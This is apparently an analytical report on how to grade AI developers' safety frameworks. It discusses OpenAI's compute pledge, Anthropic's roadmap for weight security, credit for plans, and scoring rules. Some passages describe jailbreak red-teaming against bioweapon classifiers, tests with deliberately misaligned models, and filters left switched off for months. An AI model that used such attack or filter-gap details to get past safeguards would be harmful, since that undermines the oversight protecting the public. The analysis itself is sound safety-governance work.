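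If these reports are accurate, they point strongly to unwillingness. A fairly trusting grader in 2023 might have put the chance that OpenAI would make a serious attempt at 70%, and the chance that such an attempt would succeed at 95%. Under the formula above, after learning that OpenAI had not delivered, that grader should put the probability that it never seriously tried at about 90%.

There are two reasons for caution. The pledge covered the four years to July 2027 and had no annual schedule, so OpenAI could have been planning to provide most of the computing power later. Other teams at the company also work on alignment, and outsiders do not know how much computing power they use. OpenAI could answer both points by publishing figures, and the burden is on it to do so because only it has them. Until it does, a grader has good reason to treat the pledge as one that OpenAI could have kept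 and chose not to.

### If only a pause would work

Anthropic is a harder case, because Karnofsky thought it could protect its weights from states in time only if it paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its work almost as severely. He thinks that, in the near term, a company can't take the measures needed against the best-resourced states and still develop AI at high speed.

This judgement is only partly technical, because it leaves open the possibility that a slower company could succeed. Hamlin points out that several actions can each be feasible alone but not together. Anthropic might be able to build defences against states, and it can evidently stay among the leading developers, but Karnofsky claims that it could not do both at once.

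The result of the formula therefore depends on what counts as a serious attempt. If it means trying while keeping the company's current pace, a grader might estimate a 60% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance that it would succeed, as for Company A. If it includes pausing for as long as necessary, the estimates might be a 5% chance of an attempt and a 70% chance of success. The chance of delivery is about the same (3% and 3.5%), but the company looks unable in the first case and unwilling in the second.

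A grader can separate the obstacles by imagining that the company had no competitors. It could then spend several years on its buildings, hardware and staff vetting and lose little except income. Anthropic could probably overcome most of its obstacles to SL4 this way. Reliable detection of poisoned training data might be an exception, because it needs a scientific breakthrough that the company would still have to wait for. For most of the work, then, "we could not do it" means that the company was unwilling to accept the delay while others kept going. Anthropic words its current policy in roughly this way, writing that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to its recommendations for the industry, which is a statement about the conditions under which it would act.

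A company's judgement that pausing would do more harm than good can still be correct. Anthropic replies with its collective action argument, that a company which stopped alone might make the world less safe. Karnofsky adds that a pause would help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also expects that the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade anyone, so the company would look alarmist. He thinks the leader in a race is better placed to propose a draw than someone who has dropped out. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances.

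If this is right, Anthropic would be declining to pause because it thinks a pause would defeat the purpose of the safeguard, unlike the executives who cannot bring themselves to delay a launch. For theft of weights, the argument is fairly persuasive when several developers have equally capable models and equally weak security, since a state could steal from any of them. It is much less persuasive for a developer with a clear lead, whose weights are the most worth stealing.

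Every developer can say that its competitors keep it from stopping, and if graders always accepted this argument, no developer would have a reason to stop. Graders can ask for evidence that a company is sincere. They would expect a company held back only by competition to press for rules that bind every developer, to say in advance what would make it pause, and to take the precautions that barely weaken its competitive position, such as cutting the number of people with access to its weights. Anthropic has done some of this, including committing to delay if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have contained their own risks. If a company resisted shared rules as well as a pause of its own, its argument about competitors would look like an excuse.

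In the 1970 law, Congress made the public interest and the availability of technology separate conditions, so a regulator had to decide each on its own evidence. The D.C. Circuit blurred the two somewhat by using the economic risks to decide how much proof to require that the technology was unavailable. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but would have preferred to treat the public interest as an independent ground. A grader could follow him by recording that Anthropic could probably reach SL4 at a slower pace, and then separately assessing whether slowing down alone would make people less safe.

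## Should a credible implementation plan earn partial credit?

A developer that cannot have SL4 or SL5 ready in time can still start work on it. Outsiders would mostly learn about that work from an implementation plan, a published account of how the company intends to achieve the safeguard, including the steps, dates, resources and people involved. Partial credit would give the developer some of the marks for a safeguard it has promised and planned but does not yet have.

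The case for partial credit is that two developers without SL5 can differ greatly in how prepared they are. One might have tested a small isolated network and be choosing a site for a larger one, while the other has done nothing since publishing its promise. If both score zero, readers lose information that would help them predict when better protection will arrive. But a plan does not stop anyone from stealing a model, so a grader should record credit for preparation separately from marks for protection.

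### What a plan needs to contain

A plan is evidence of a serious attempt only if companies that mean to deliver are more likely to publish such a plan than companies that don't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of a serious attempt after seeing the plan = odds before × P(plan | serious attempt) ÷ P(plan | no serious attempt).

To use invented numbers, suppose a grader starts with a 30% chance that a company will seriously attempt SL5. Almost any company can write a page of good intentions, so perhaps 90% of serious companies and 80% of the others would publish one. Reading it raises the grader's estimate only to about 33%. A plan that shows the company has already hired specialists and ordered hardware is much harder to fake. If 60% of serious companies and only 10% of the others would publish one, the estimate rises to 72%. A grader should therefore look at what a plan contains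 before giving credit for it.

Six elements do most of the work.

| Element | Useful version for SL5 | Decorative version |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | Researchers complete an ordinary training task on a small isolated network | "We will explore advanced security" |
| Dates | The small network runs by June, and the company chooses a site for a full facility by December | "In the coming years" |
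| Owner | A named executive who can move staff from other projects | "Our teams" |
| Resources | A minimum number of engineers and a budget | "Significant investment" |
| Test of success | Hired attackers spend three months trying to remove a dummy file and fail | The company is satisfied with its progress |
| Response to failure | The board decides, and announces, whether training may continue | The company sets a new date |

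Intermediate results matter most when the safeguard is years away, because without them nobody can tell whether the company is on schedule. An owner matters because hard safeguards need work from many departments, as ASL-3 did. The company has to write its test before it knows the result, or it can define success as whatever it managed to do. If the plan states how the company will respond to failure, readers know what protection to expect in the meantime.

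What counts as a good intermediate result depends on why the safeguard is out of reach. A plan for a secure building can give a date for each stage of construction. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough in detecting poisoned training data, so a company can promise only to run certain experiments and report the results. If the safeguard depends on government vetting, the company can promise to submit a proposal by a certain date, but not that officials will accept it. If the safeguard is out of reach only because the company is moving too fast, a plan that never mentions slowing down omits the main step.

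A plan can lack most of these elements and still be carried out. In October 2024 Anthropic published a description of its future ASL-3 safeguards, including four layers of defence against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring that looks for threats afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. It gave no dates, budget or test of success, and called the description non-binding. Seven months later it activated ASL-3. Readers in 2024 had little basis for predicting this, though, except that many of the listed security measures were already in place.

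### How climate researchers rated net-zero pledges

Climate researchers have had to decide how much to believe promises about the distant future. Many governments have pledged to reach net zero, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits, by around mid-century. Researchers who assumed that governments would keep every pledge projected that warming would stop between 1.5 and 2°C. Those who counted only existing policies projected 2.5 to 3°C by 2100, with further warming after that.

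Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues (2023), in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, tried to estimate outcomes between these forecasts. They checked whether each target was legally binding, whether there was a credible policy plan for implementing it, and whether the country's existing policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. They combined the answers into a rating of higher, lower or much lower confidence. The European Union did well on all three and got the higher rating. A poor result on any one reduced the rating, so a country could not get the higher rating with a good plan alone. About 90% of the targets were rated lower or much lower confidence.

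They then projected warming several times, counting more of the pledges each time.

| What the projection counts | Median projected warming this century |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The above and lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| Current policies and all net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C |

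Discounting the weaker net-zero targets raised projected warming from 1.9 to 2.4°C. These are middle estimates with wide ranges. Even if countries met all their higher-confidence targets, Rogelj and colleagues found a one-in-ten chance of 3.2°C.

They thought it natural for governments to set targets before implementing them, since promising what is bound to happen anyway shows no extra ambition. They did not conclude that governments should stop setting targets they might miss, but they warned that neither a law nor a plan guarantees the result, so governments have to turn their plans into policies that cut emissions soon.

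A grader of safety frameworks could copy the method fairly directly by asking whether the safeguard is a binding commitment, whether it has a credible plan, and whether the company's recent work has already improved its protection. The grader could also publish two estimates of a developer's future security, one that assumes the developer will keep every promise and one that counts only the credible promises. Readers would see how much of the apparent safety depends on weak promises.

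The obvious weakness of the ratings is that nobody can check them for decades. Rogelj and colleagues chose sensible features, but they could not show that countries with these features reach net zero more often. AI developers set goals that are due within months, so graders of their plans can find out much sooner whether their ratings predict anything.

### The status of Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a useful example because the company keeps a dated log of changes and an archive of old goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to maintain a roadmap of goals that are "ambitious but achievable". The company must therefore have a plan, but it doesn't have to meet the goals in it. Each risk report must cover changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed.

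Anthropic hopes the published goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes departments cooperate on work they would otherwise put off. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals. It removes some details from the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the whole document.

Anthropic promises only to try not to lower a goal merely because the company can't meet it. It can still lower a goal because its priorities have changed or it has changed its mind about what reduces risk.

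Those motives are hard to separate from difficulty. When Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks in May 2026, it said its staff could be better used elsewhere and, in the same entry, doubted that the networks were feasible soon. It kept the goal, so it did not break its rule. But if it had dropped the goal, outsiders could not have told which reason led to the decision.

### What became of the goals

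Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), preserves the original wording of each goal. Together with the live page, it gives this record up to 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Kind of goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three security research projects | Begin | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | Study | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
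| Publish proposals for policymakers | Advocate | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Work out what isolated networks would need | Study | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Marked complete |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | Prototype | 30 September 2026 | Marked complete |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published constitution | Maintain a safeguard | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with parts achieved |
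| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | Build a testing method | 1 January 2027 | Marked complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | Achieve protection | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | Achieve protection | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | Achieve protection | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Anthropic met or nearly met most of its target dates, which counts in its favour. But every goal it has completed was to begin, study, prototype, test or advocate something, and the goals that would put new protection in place are unfinished. Reporting only the share of completed goals would make Anthropic look much closer to strong security than it is.

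The company's security research projects are an example of this. In February it was "highly confident" that it could choose and start some of them by April. Its candidates included a pilot scheme for vetting staff in sensitive jobs and a system in which researchers would never handle the weights directly. It chose a mock secure research environment, meant to show how its work would function under extreme security, and provable inference, which signs a model's outputs so that a checker can tell which weights produced them. This would help reveal whether an attacker had altered the model.

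After starting the projects, Anthropic replaced the original goal with more specific ones, which is good planning. For the secure environment, it promised to list the necessary components, do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and decide on next steps within two weeks after that. It warned that it might then give the project a lower priority.

In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal. It had made the inventory and begun to use some of the listed controls, which was more than it had promised. But the simulation was originally meant to include physical security to match the isolated networks, and the company put its effort elsewhere. The public update also gives no figures for cost or time, and it does not address the doubt from May about whether isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. Anthropic had said it hoped this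 phase of work would give it a more confident view, but the roadmap does not include one.

A grader could reasonably give most of the credit for the study and some for the controls, but the next stage has no date. Running models in isolated environments, as Anthropic plans to do, would not show that researchers could train models there. The company's October list has no separate goal for isolated networks, although it added the physical security of its data centres to the broader security goal for July 2027.

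The other project has a clearer result, a prototype that works on Anthropic's live systems and now signs all internal traffic between its models and the software that uses them. The signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on provable inference, so outsiders have some technical work to examine. The company has since renamed the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get the same assurance. That may be right, but a grader should keep using the original description, since a looser name could make the next goal easier to meet.

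### The jailbreak goal and the retired goal

The goal for red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, came closest to having a proper test. Anthropic already paid outsiders who found jailbreaks, and in February it set out to build an internal method at least as effective as all of them combined. It said its confidence was moderate because this was a research problem. It also said it would judge the result in a report comparing the two sets of findings.

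It finished nearly three months early. Its automated system attempted the same eight questions it had set for outside testers, against three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months.

This is a good result on a test that Anthropic wrote in advance, but the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, and the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic also judged the result itself and had not yet published the detailed account it planned. A method for finding jailbreaks improves protection only when the company fixes what it finds, so a grader should not treat the goal as evidence that the classifiers had become harder to defeat.

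The alignment goal went less well. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ran the check, found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It also tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but admitted that it had done this less extensively than planned. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date while it considered what would work better.

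Anthropic had changed the same goal before. It first said it would publish a new constitution within 90 days of updating it internally. In July it moved the start of the 90 days to when it deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company, and called this a clarification. The new wording is more precise but also gives the company more time. A grader who read only the latest version would miss both this change and the abandoned check.

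### Whether the plan would arrive in time

Anthropic expected to achieve most of its roadmap goals by the time it reached the threshold for automated research, possibly as soon as early 2027. When it declared in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, it still had about seven weeks to finish its monitoring and attack-investigation goals and more than seven months to finish its main security goal. It could meet all of these deadlines and still have some of the planned protection in place only after reaching the threshold it was preparing for.

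This was partly bad luck with a forecast, but a grader could have seen the weakness in advance, because the July 2027 target fell after the earliest date Anthropic thought it might need the protection. A plan for an if-then commitment should therefore give the order of events as well as the dates. If the safeguard is due after the model, the company has to explain in the plan what it will do in between.

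Of the six elements, the roadmap covers intermediate results and dates well, and tests unevenly. The archived goals don't name the people responsible for them or give minimum budgets or staff numbers. The policy does make one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for overseeing its implementation, including whether the work gets enough resources. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to report that, but nothing else follows automatically.

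Anthropic's work towards SL4 would not get the higher rating by the standards of Rogelj and colleagues, because the company only recommends SL4 and has an incomplete plan for reaching it. Anthropic has made some recent progress on security, so it would still do better than a company with no plan.

Plans like this seem to have been uncommon, at least in the first half of 2026. In March, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps too. The low grades for existential safety in the July AI Safety Index also suggest that detailed plans were rare. OpenAI's superalignment pledge included a deadline and a share of computing power for the work, but no annual schedule that outsiders could use to measure progress.

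### Plans are cheap

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the rewritten policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so he thinks everything depends on trusting the company. He finds some good details in the roadmap but considers most of it very high level. He does not object in principle to combining firm commitments with aspirational goals, but he could not find any firm commitments.

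That goes a little too far, because Anthropic committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections and publishing risk reports. Mowshowitz would reply that Anthropic can rewrite those commitments too. He is right that the roadmap gives a reader little to enforce, and a grader should not give a goal the same credit as a binding promise.

The minimum staffing or spending that Williams and Freund proposed would help, and they think it would cost Anthropic relatively little. For example, the company could promise to keep at least 30 engineers working on isolated networks until the end of 2027 and to publish the number every quarter. This promise would be expensive for a company that didn't intend to do the work, so making it would be better evidence of intentions than another paragraph of goals.

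Anthropic may well have been right to move people from isolated networks to ordinary hardening in May 2026, but a strict staffing minimum for the isolated-network project would have forced it to choose between breaking a commitment and keeping people on less useful work. Anthropic could avoid this by setting the minimum for security as a whole, or by letting its board approve a transfer and publish the reason.

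Spending also shows only that a company is trying. In the formula for delivery, it raises the estimated chance of a serious attempt but gives little evidence that the attempt will succeed. A grader needs results from prototypes and tests to judge that. A developer with a large budget and no working prototype after two years might deserve credit for effort and a lower estimate of feasibility.

### Developers grade themselves

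Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call grading its own homework. This tempts the company to choose easy goals or count a partial result as a success, so an outsider would want to check a verdict like "broadly achieved".

Self-assessments can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, that exchanges with contractors had run for eleven months without its existing filters against biological weapons. In the same report, Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. If a company can be mistaken about whether an existing safeguard is switched on, graders should be cautious about its claim to have finished a new one.

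The same disclosure is some evidence that self-reporting can work. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports, but in his August review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that he had been wrong. Anthropic had revealed a good deal of alarming information that it did not have to. He still thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review, should at least request one for the next report.

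Outside evaluators have already reviewed some of Anthropic's claims, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it also published the less welcome finding that they might already have crossed a threshold.

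These reviews dealt with risk, but a reviewer could check roadmap goals in the same way. Ideally, the reviewer would compare the evidence with the archived wording of each goal and ignore the company's summary. For isolated networks, the reviewer could read the analysis of costs and timelines and confirm that it exists, without publishing details useful to an attacker. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would be well placed to make these checks.

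Anthropic's policy may soon require a broader review. The company must get one whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated research that it declared met in November, though not by its newest model alone. If the requirement applies, outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the whole report, including the section on missed goals.

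Until someone independent has checked a goal, a grader can give credit for public, verifiable work, such as the research on provable inference, and less for results that only the company has seen. Readers can't check those results themselves, but a developer with a good reason for secrecy can let an auditor do so, which makes this approach less harsh than it may seem.

### Credit for plans could reward delay

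A company could collect partial credit for years by finishing one study and announcing another, and might never build the safeguard. It would always have a plan, usually with dates a few months away. Companies have sometimes abandoned climate targets without reporting the result, and a steady supply of new goals would make an abandoned one harder to notice.

Some roadmap goals would be almost impossible to fail. After its study of data retention, Anthropic promised either to publish a new goal within six weeks or to announce that it would not. It announced that it would not, because a major project on the subject was already under way and it thought other internal processes would keep the project moving. For January 2027, it has promised either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. These goals are honest and informative, but the company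 can meet them without making anyone safer, so meeting them should not earn credit towards a safeguard.

A grader can limit the problem by giving credit for each stage only once. A company would earn some credit for its first feasibility study, then more for a working prototype, for regular use in part of the company, and finally for protection that outsiders have tested. A second study would earn nothing unless the first had found a problem that required one. If the company postpones a stage, it should lose credit unless it can show that the delay was outside its control or that it postponed the stage to pursue a better way to reduce the same risk. Making credit expire would put more pressure on the company.

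Refusing all credit until the safeguard works would avoid rewarding delay, but it would also give developers less reason to start early. A developer that spent three years preparing for SL5 would score the same during that time as one that did nothing. Early work is especially valuable for security because buildings and chips take so long to produce.

A plan faces a harder test when a model approaches a threshold than when one of the plan's deadlines arrives. Mowshowitz thinks developers should honour their thresholds even when they come to believe this is unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has any firm requirement to be ready to pause. The roadmap does not make training or release depend on meeting its goals, so readers could not learn from it what the company would do if its safeguards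 fell behind.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. The pause went further than the roadmap required and deserves credit as conduct, but a rule published in advance would have been more useful to readers. To earn much credit for SL4, a plan would have to state whether training and internal use would wait too, because holding back a release does little to prevent theft.

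## How do different scoring rules change the grade?

Two graders can agree on every fact about a safety framework and still rank it differently, because they combine the facts differently. In an invented example, four developers each expect to build a model that a hostile state would want to steal. For each framework, a grader estimates how much protection the model would have if the developer kept its promise, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the chance that the developer will keep it.

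| Framework | What the developer writes | Protection if kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A modest binding promise | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| B | An ambitious binding promise, with no plan and no stop rule | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | A's binding promise, plus a harder safeguard labelled as a goal | 0.4, plus 0.5 for the goal | 0.95 for the promise, 0.2 for the goal |
| D | B's promise, plus a rule not to train the model until the safeguard is ready | 0.9 | 0.1 for the safeguard, and 0.5 that the developer obeys the rule if the safeguard is late |

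C's goal has a better chance than B's promise because C's developer has a credible plan for reaching it.

### Expected protection

The most direct rule is to multiply each amount of protection by the chance that the developer will deliver it, then add up the results:

A: 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38

B: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

C: 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.48

D: 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.495

D's score counts waiting as equal to the promised safeguard, since nobody can steal a model that the developer hasn't trained. D comes first by a small margin, but its lead depends on how much the grader trusts the developer to obey the stop rule. If the grader puts the chance of that at only 20%, D's score falls to about 0.25, well below A's. D beats A only if the chance is above about 36%, and beats C only if it is above about 48%.

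The stop rule adds 0.405 to B's score, which is more than A earns in total. A developer can write such a rule in one sentence, so a grader should want better evidence for this estimate than for any other in the example. OpenAI's delays to Astra lasted only weeks, but D's developer might have to wait years.

These sums also assume that a failed promise protects nothing, which is too harsh. A developer that tried to reach SL5 and missed would usually still have some security. If every failure left protection worth 0.3, A would score 0.395, B 0.36, C 0.495 and D 0.63, putting B nearly level with A. But a broken promise can do harm if governments or other companies relied on it. If each failure counted as −0.1, B would score exactly zero and A would barely change. The grader can narrow the range of values for a failed promise by finding out how well the developer protects its weights today, but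 still has to choose a figure and should publish it.

### Three other rules

A grader could give marks for the text alone. Suppose firm promises earn full marks for their ambition and labelled goals earn half. C then scores 0.65, which is 0.4 for its promise and 0.25 for its goal.

Another option is to average ambition (the mark for the text) and deliverability (the chance that the developer keeps its binding promises). For D this chance is 0.55, because the developer can keep its promise either by delivering the safeguard or by waiting.

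The grader could also publish those two numbers as separate grades and never combine them.

| Framework | Expected protection | Text alone | Average | Separate grades for ambition and deliverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.40 and 0.95 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 and 0.95 |
| D | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.90 and 0.55 |

Scoring the text alone instead of expected protection moves B from last place to joint first and A from third to last. Averaging puts C ahead of D and leaves B last, but with about three-quarters of A's marks, compared with less than a quarter under expected protection.

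A worse problem with averaging is that it gives credit to a developer that promises nothing. That developer cannot break a promise, so it scores 0 for ambition and 1 for deliverability, which averages to 0.5, the same as B. Multiplying the two scores gives it 0, because its ambition score is 0.

Real rankings also reverse. The paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper attributes the difference partly to Google DeepMind's more discretionary wording. Other graders also counted things such as safety research and published test results.

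Separate grades settle only some of the comparisons. C is at least as good as A on both grades, and D is at least as good as B. Whether A is better than B, or C better than D, depends on how much a reader cares about each grade. Leaving those comparisons open is honest, but many readers will still want a winner. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) summarised one semiannual ranking partly by naming the top scorer. If a grader refuses to rank companies, a journalist may do it instead, using a cruder rule.

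### What a developer would write to get the top grade

If graders mark only the text, a developer has an incentive to write B instead of C, because turning C's goal into a flat promise raises the grade by 0.25 without any extra work on security.

With separate grades, B's developer could advertise only its 0.90 for ambition, and A's developer only its 0.95 for deliverability. Graders could discourage this by always printing the grades together, but they can't control what a company puts in a press release.

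Under the averaging rule, a developer gains as much by raising deliverability as by raising ambition, and raising deliverability is often easier because the developer can delete whatever looks difficult. B's developer could delete its whole promise without lowering its score.

Expected protection gives better incentives. A developer aiming for the top score would combine C and D, with a binding promise it can keep, a harder goal, and a rule to wait if it misses the goal. Using the same estimates, this would score about 0.69:

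0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.38 ≈ 0.69

The terms cover reaching the goal, missing it and waiting, and missing it and carrying on with only the modest safeguard.

A developer could still game this rule by padding its framework with vague goals. Ten of them, each worth 0.1 with a 0.1 chance of success, would add as much as C's one serious goal. The grader can prevent this by giving no credit to a goal without a credible plan and by counting overlapping goals once. Developers would also try to overstate their chances of success, which is harder to prevent.

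Some graders may want to punish infeasible promises more heavily, perhaps by squaring the chance before multiplying it by the protection. This can push developers to promise too little. For example, a developer might be able to promise either protection worth 0.4 with a 0.95 chance, as in A, or protection worth 0.7 with a 0.6 chance. The harder promise has the higher expected protection, 0.42 against 0.38. With the chance squared, it scores only 0.25 against 0.36 for the modest promise, so the developer would choose the modest one and the public would probably be less safe.

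A grader worried about the harm from broken promises can deduct marks for them. If the deduction is 0.1 per broken promise, as in the earlier calculation, the harder promise scores 0.38 and the modest one 0.375. The developer then has almost no reason to prefer either, which seems about right for two promises this close.

### Credit that expires

C earns 0.10 for its goal before its developer has delivered anything. Without an end date, C could keep that credit forever. The grader can prevent this by tying the credit to a deadline and revising the credit at each milestone.

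Suppose the goal is due at the end of 2028, with a milestone every six months. Suppose also that developers who go on to deliver on time miss a given milestone 30% of the time, while the others miss it 80% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these results, if the milestones are independent of one another:

| What happens | Chance of reaching the goal | Credit for the goal | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
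| The developer publishes the goal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| It meets the first milestone | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| It misses the first milestone | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| It misses the first two milestones | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| The deadline passes without the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

A developer that delivers the safeguard gets the full 0.5 instead of partial credit. A grader who has no figures for how often developers miss milestones could halve the credit after each miss, which is slightly more lenient than the table. Announcing the rate in advance matters more than the exact rate, because then nobody can accuse the grader of inventing a penalty for one company.

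A developer might try to keep the credit by replacing an old goal with a new one. The old goal's record should therefore carry over to the new one, unless the new one is for a different safeguard. Moving a deadline from 2028 to 2030, for example, would not restore credit the developer had already lost.

To apply these rules, a grader needs the old versions of the framework, which are easier to get from some companies than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that, during its evaluation, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. xAI lost marks, and the paper found no clear justification for the changes. The paper also found that Google DeepMind had removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from its threshold for AI research.

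The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, should help here. Developers that sign it agree to attach a changelog to every framework update, explaining what they changed and why.

Under a text-only rule, B's developer could keep a top score for two years, then delete its promise just before the model arrived. Lower marks for the new text would not take back the credit it earned from the old text. A grader could deduct some of that credit from the next few grades. The deduction should be smaller for a developer that admits the problem early, or it would encourage developers to leave an unreachable promise in place.

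### Scoring the developer's own forecasts

So far the grader has estimated every probability, although the developer usually knows more. Collman and colleagues wanted companies to publish their own probabilities. A grader can give companies a reason to publish honest forecasts by scoring them after the deadline.

A common scoring rule is squared error. The grader records 1 if the developer met its target and 0 if it missed, subtracts the forecast, and squares the difference. The result is a penalty, so lower is better. A developer that misses a target after giving it a 20% chance gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, while one that misses after giving it a 90% chance gets 0.9² = 0.81. If they had met their targets, the penalties would have been 0.64 and 0.01.

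If the developer really believes the chance is p but publishes r, it should expect a penalty of

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The developer's forecast affects only the first part, which is zero when r equals p, so an honest forecast gives the lowest expected penalty. If the developer believes the probability is 20%, it expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.65 for reporting 90%. A scoring rule is called strictly proper when only the honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty.

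Under this rule, B's developer could still publish an ambitious target, but it would have to state a probability of success near 10% or expect a large penalty. Readers would then learn that the target will probably be missed, which they couldn't tell from the promise alone.

If developers care only about coming first, honesty is no longer their best strategy. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two people who forecast the same event, one believing it has a 0.8 chance and the other 0.9. If both are honest, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely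 entries as well as the games.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty the best strategy. They solve the problem with a lottery that gives better forecasters better odds. Nobody would accept a lottery to decide which AI developer is the most candid, so graders would do better to publish each developer's penalty without naming a winner.

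A developer also influences whether its forecast comes true. Suppose C's developer has given its goal a 20% chance. Its penalty is 0.64 if it delivers and 0.04 if it doesn't, so a grader who scored only forecasts would reward it for giving up. It could reduce the penalty to 0 by forecasting 0% and never starting.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows more generally that strictly proper rules no longer guarantee honesty when experts can change the probability of a yes-or-no event by forecasting it, even if lying carries an expected penalty. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest making the forecast conditional on whatever it might influence. Their example is a forecast of rising Covid cases, which can prove wrong because officials respond by imposing social distancing.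 A forecaster could avoid this by giving one number for cases with social distancing and another for cases without it.

An AI developer could likewise write that SL4 has a 40% chance of being ready by the end of 2028 if it assigns 50 engineers to the work, and a 5% chance if it assigns ten. This would also help a grader tell inability from unwillingness. But the developer will try only one staffing level, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. A company that didn't want to do the work could claim that even 50 engineers would almost certainly fail.

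Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional forecasts alone do not make ordinary scoring rules reliable. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster for how good the outcome is and add a suitably scaled score for accuracy. A similar approach would work for safety frameworks. Delivering C's goal adds 0.5 to the protection its developer has in place, and can raise the forecast penalty by at most 1, if the developer had forecast 0%. If the grader gives forecasts less than half the weight of protection, delivering the safeguard always improves the developer's total score, though the developer still has to pay for the work.

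Developers could also lower their penalty by choosing easy targets. One that correctly gives 99% to a string of trivial targets will have an average penalty of about 0.01, while an honest developer with a difficult target expects 0.16. The grader can correct for this by making its own forecast of each target and subtracting its own penalty from the developer's. If the grader said 30% and the developer said 20%, and the target was missed, the developer did better by 0.05. This does not weaken the incentive to be honest, because the developer cannot change the grader's forecast once it is made. One forecast is weak evidence, so a grader would still need results from many targets before calling a company candid or overconfident.

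### When the grader is wrong about feasibility

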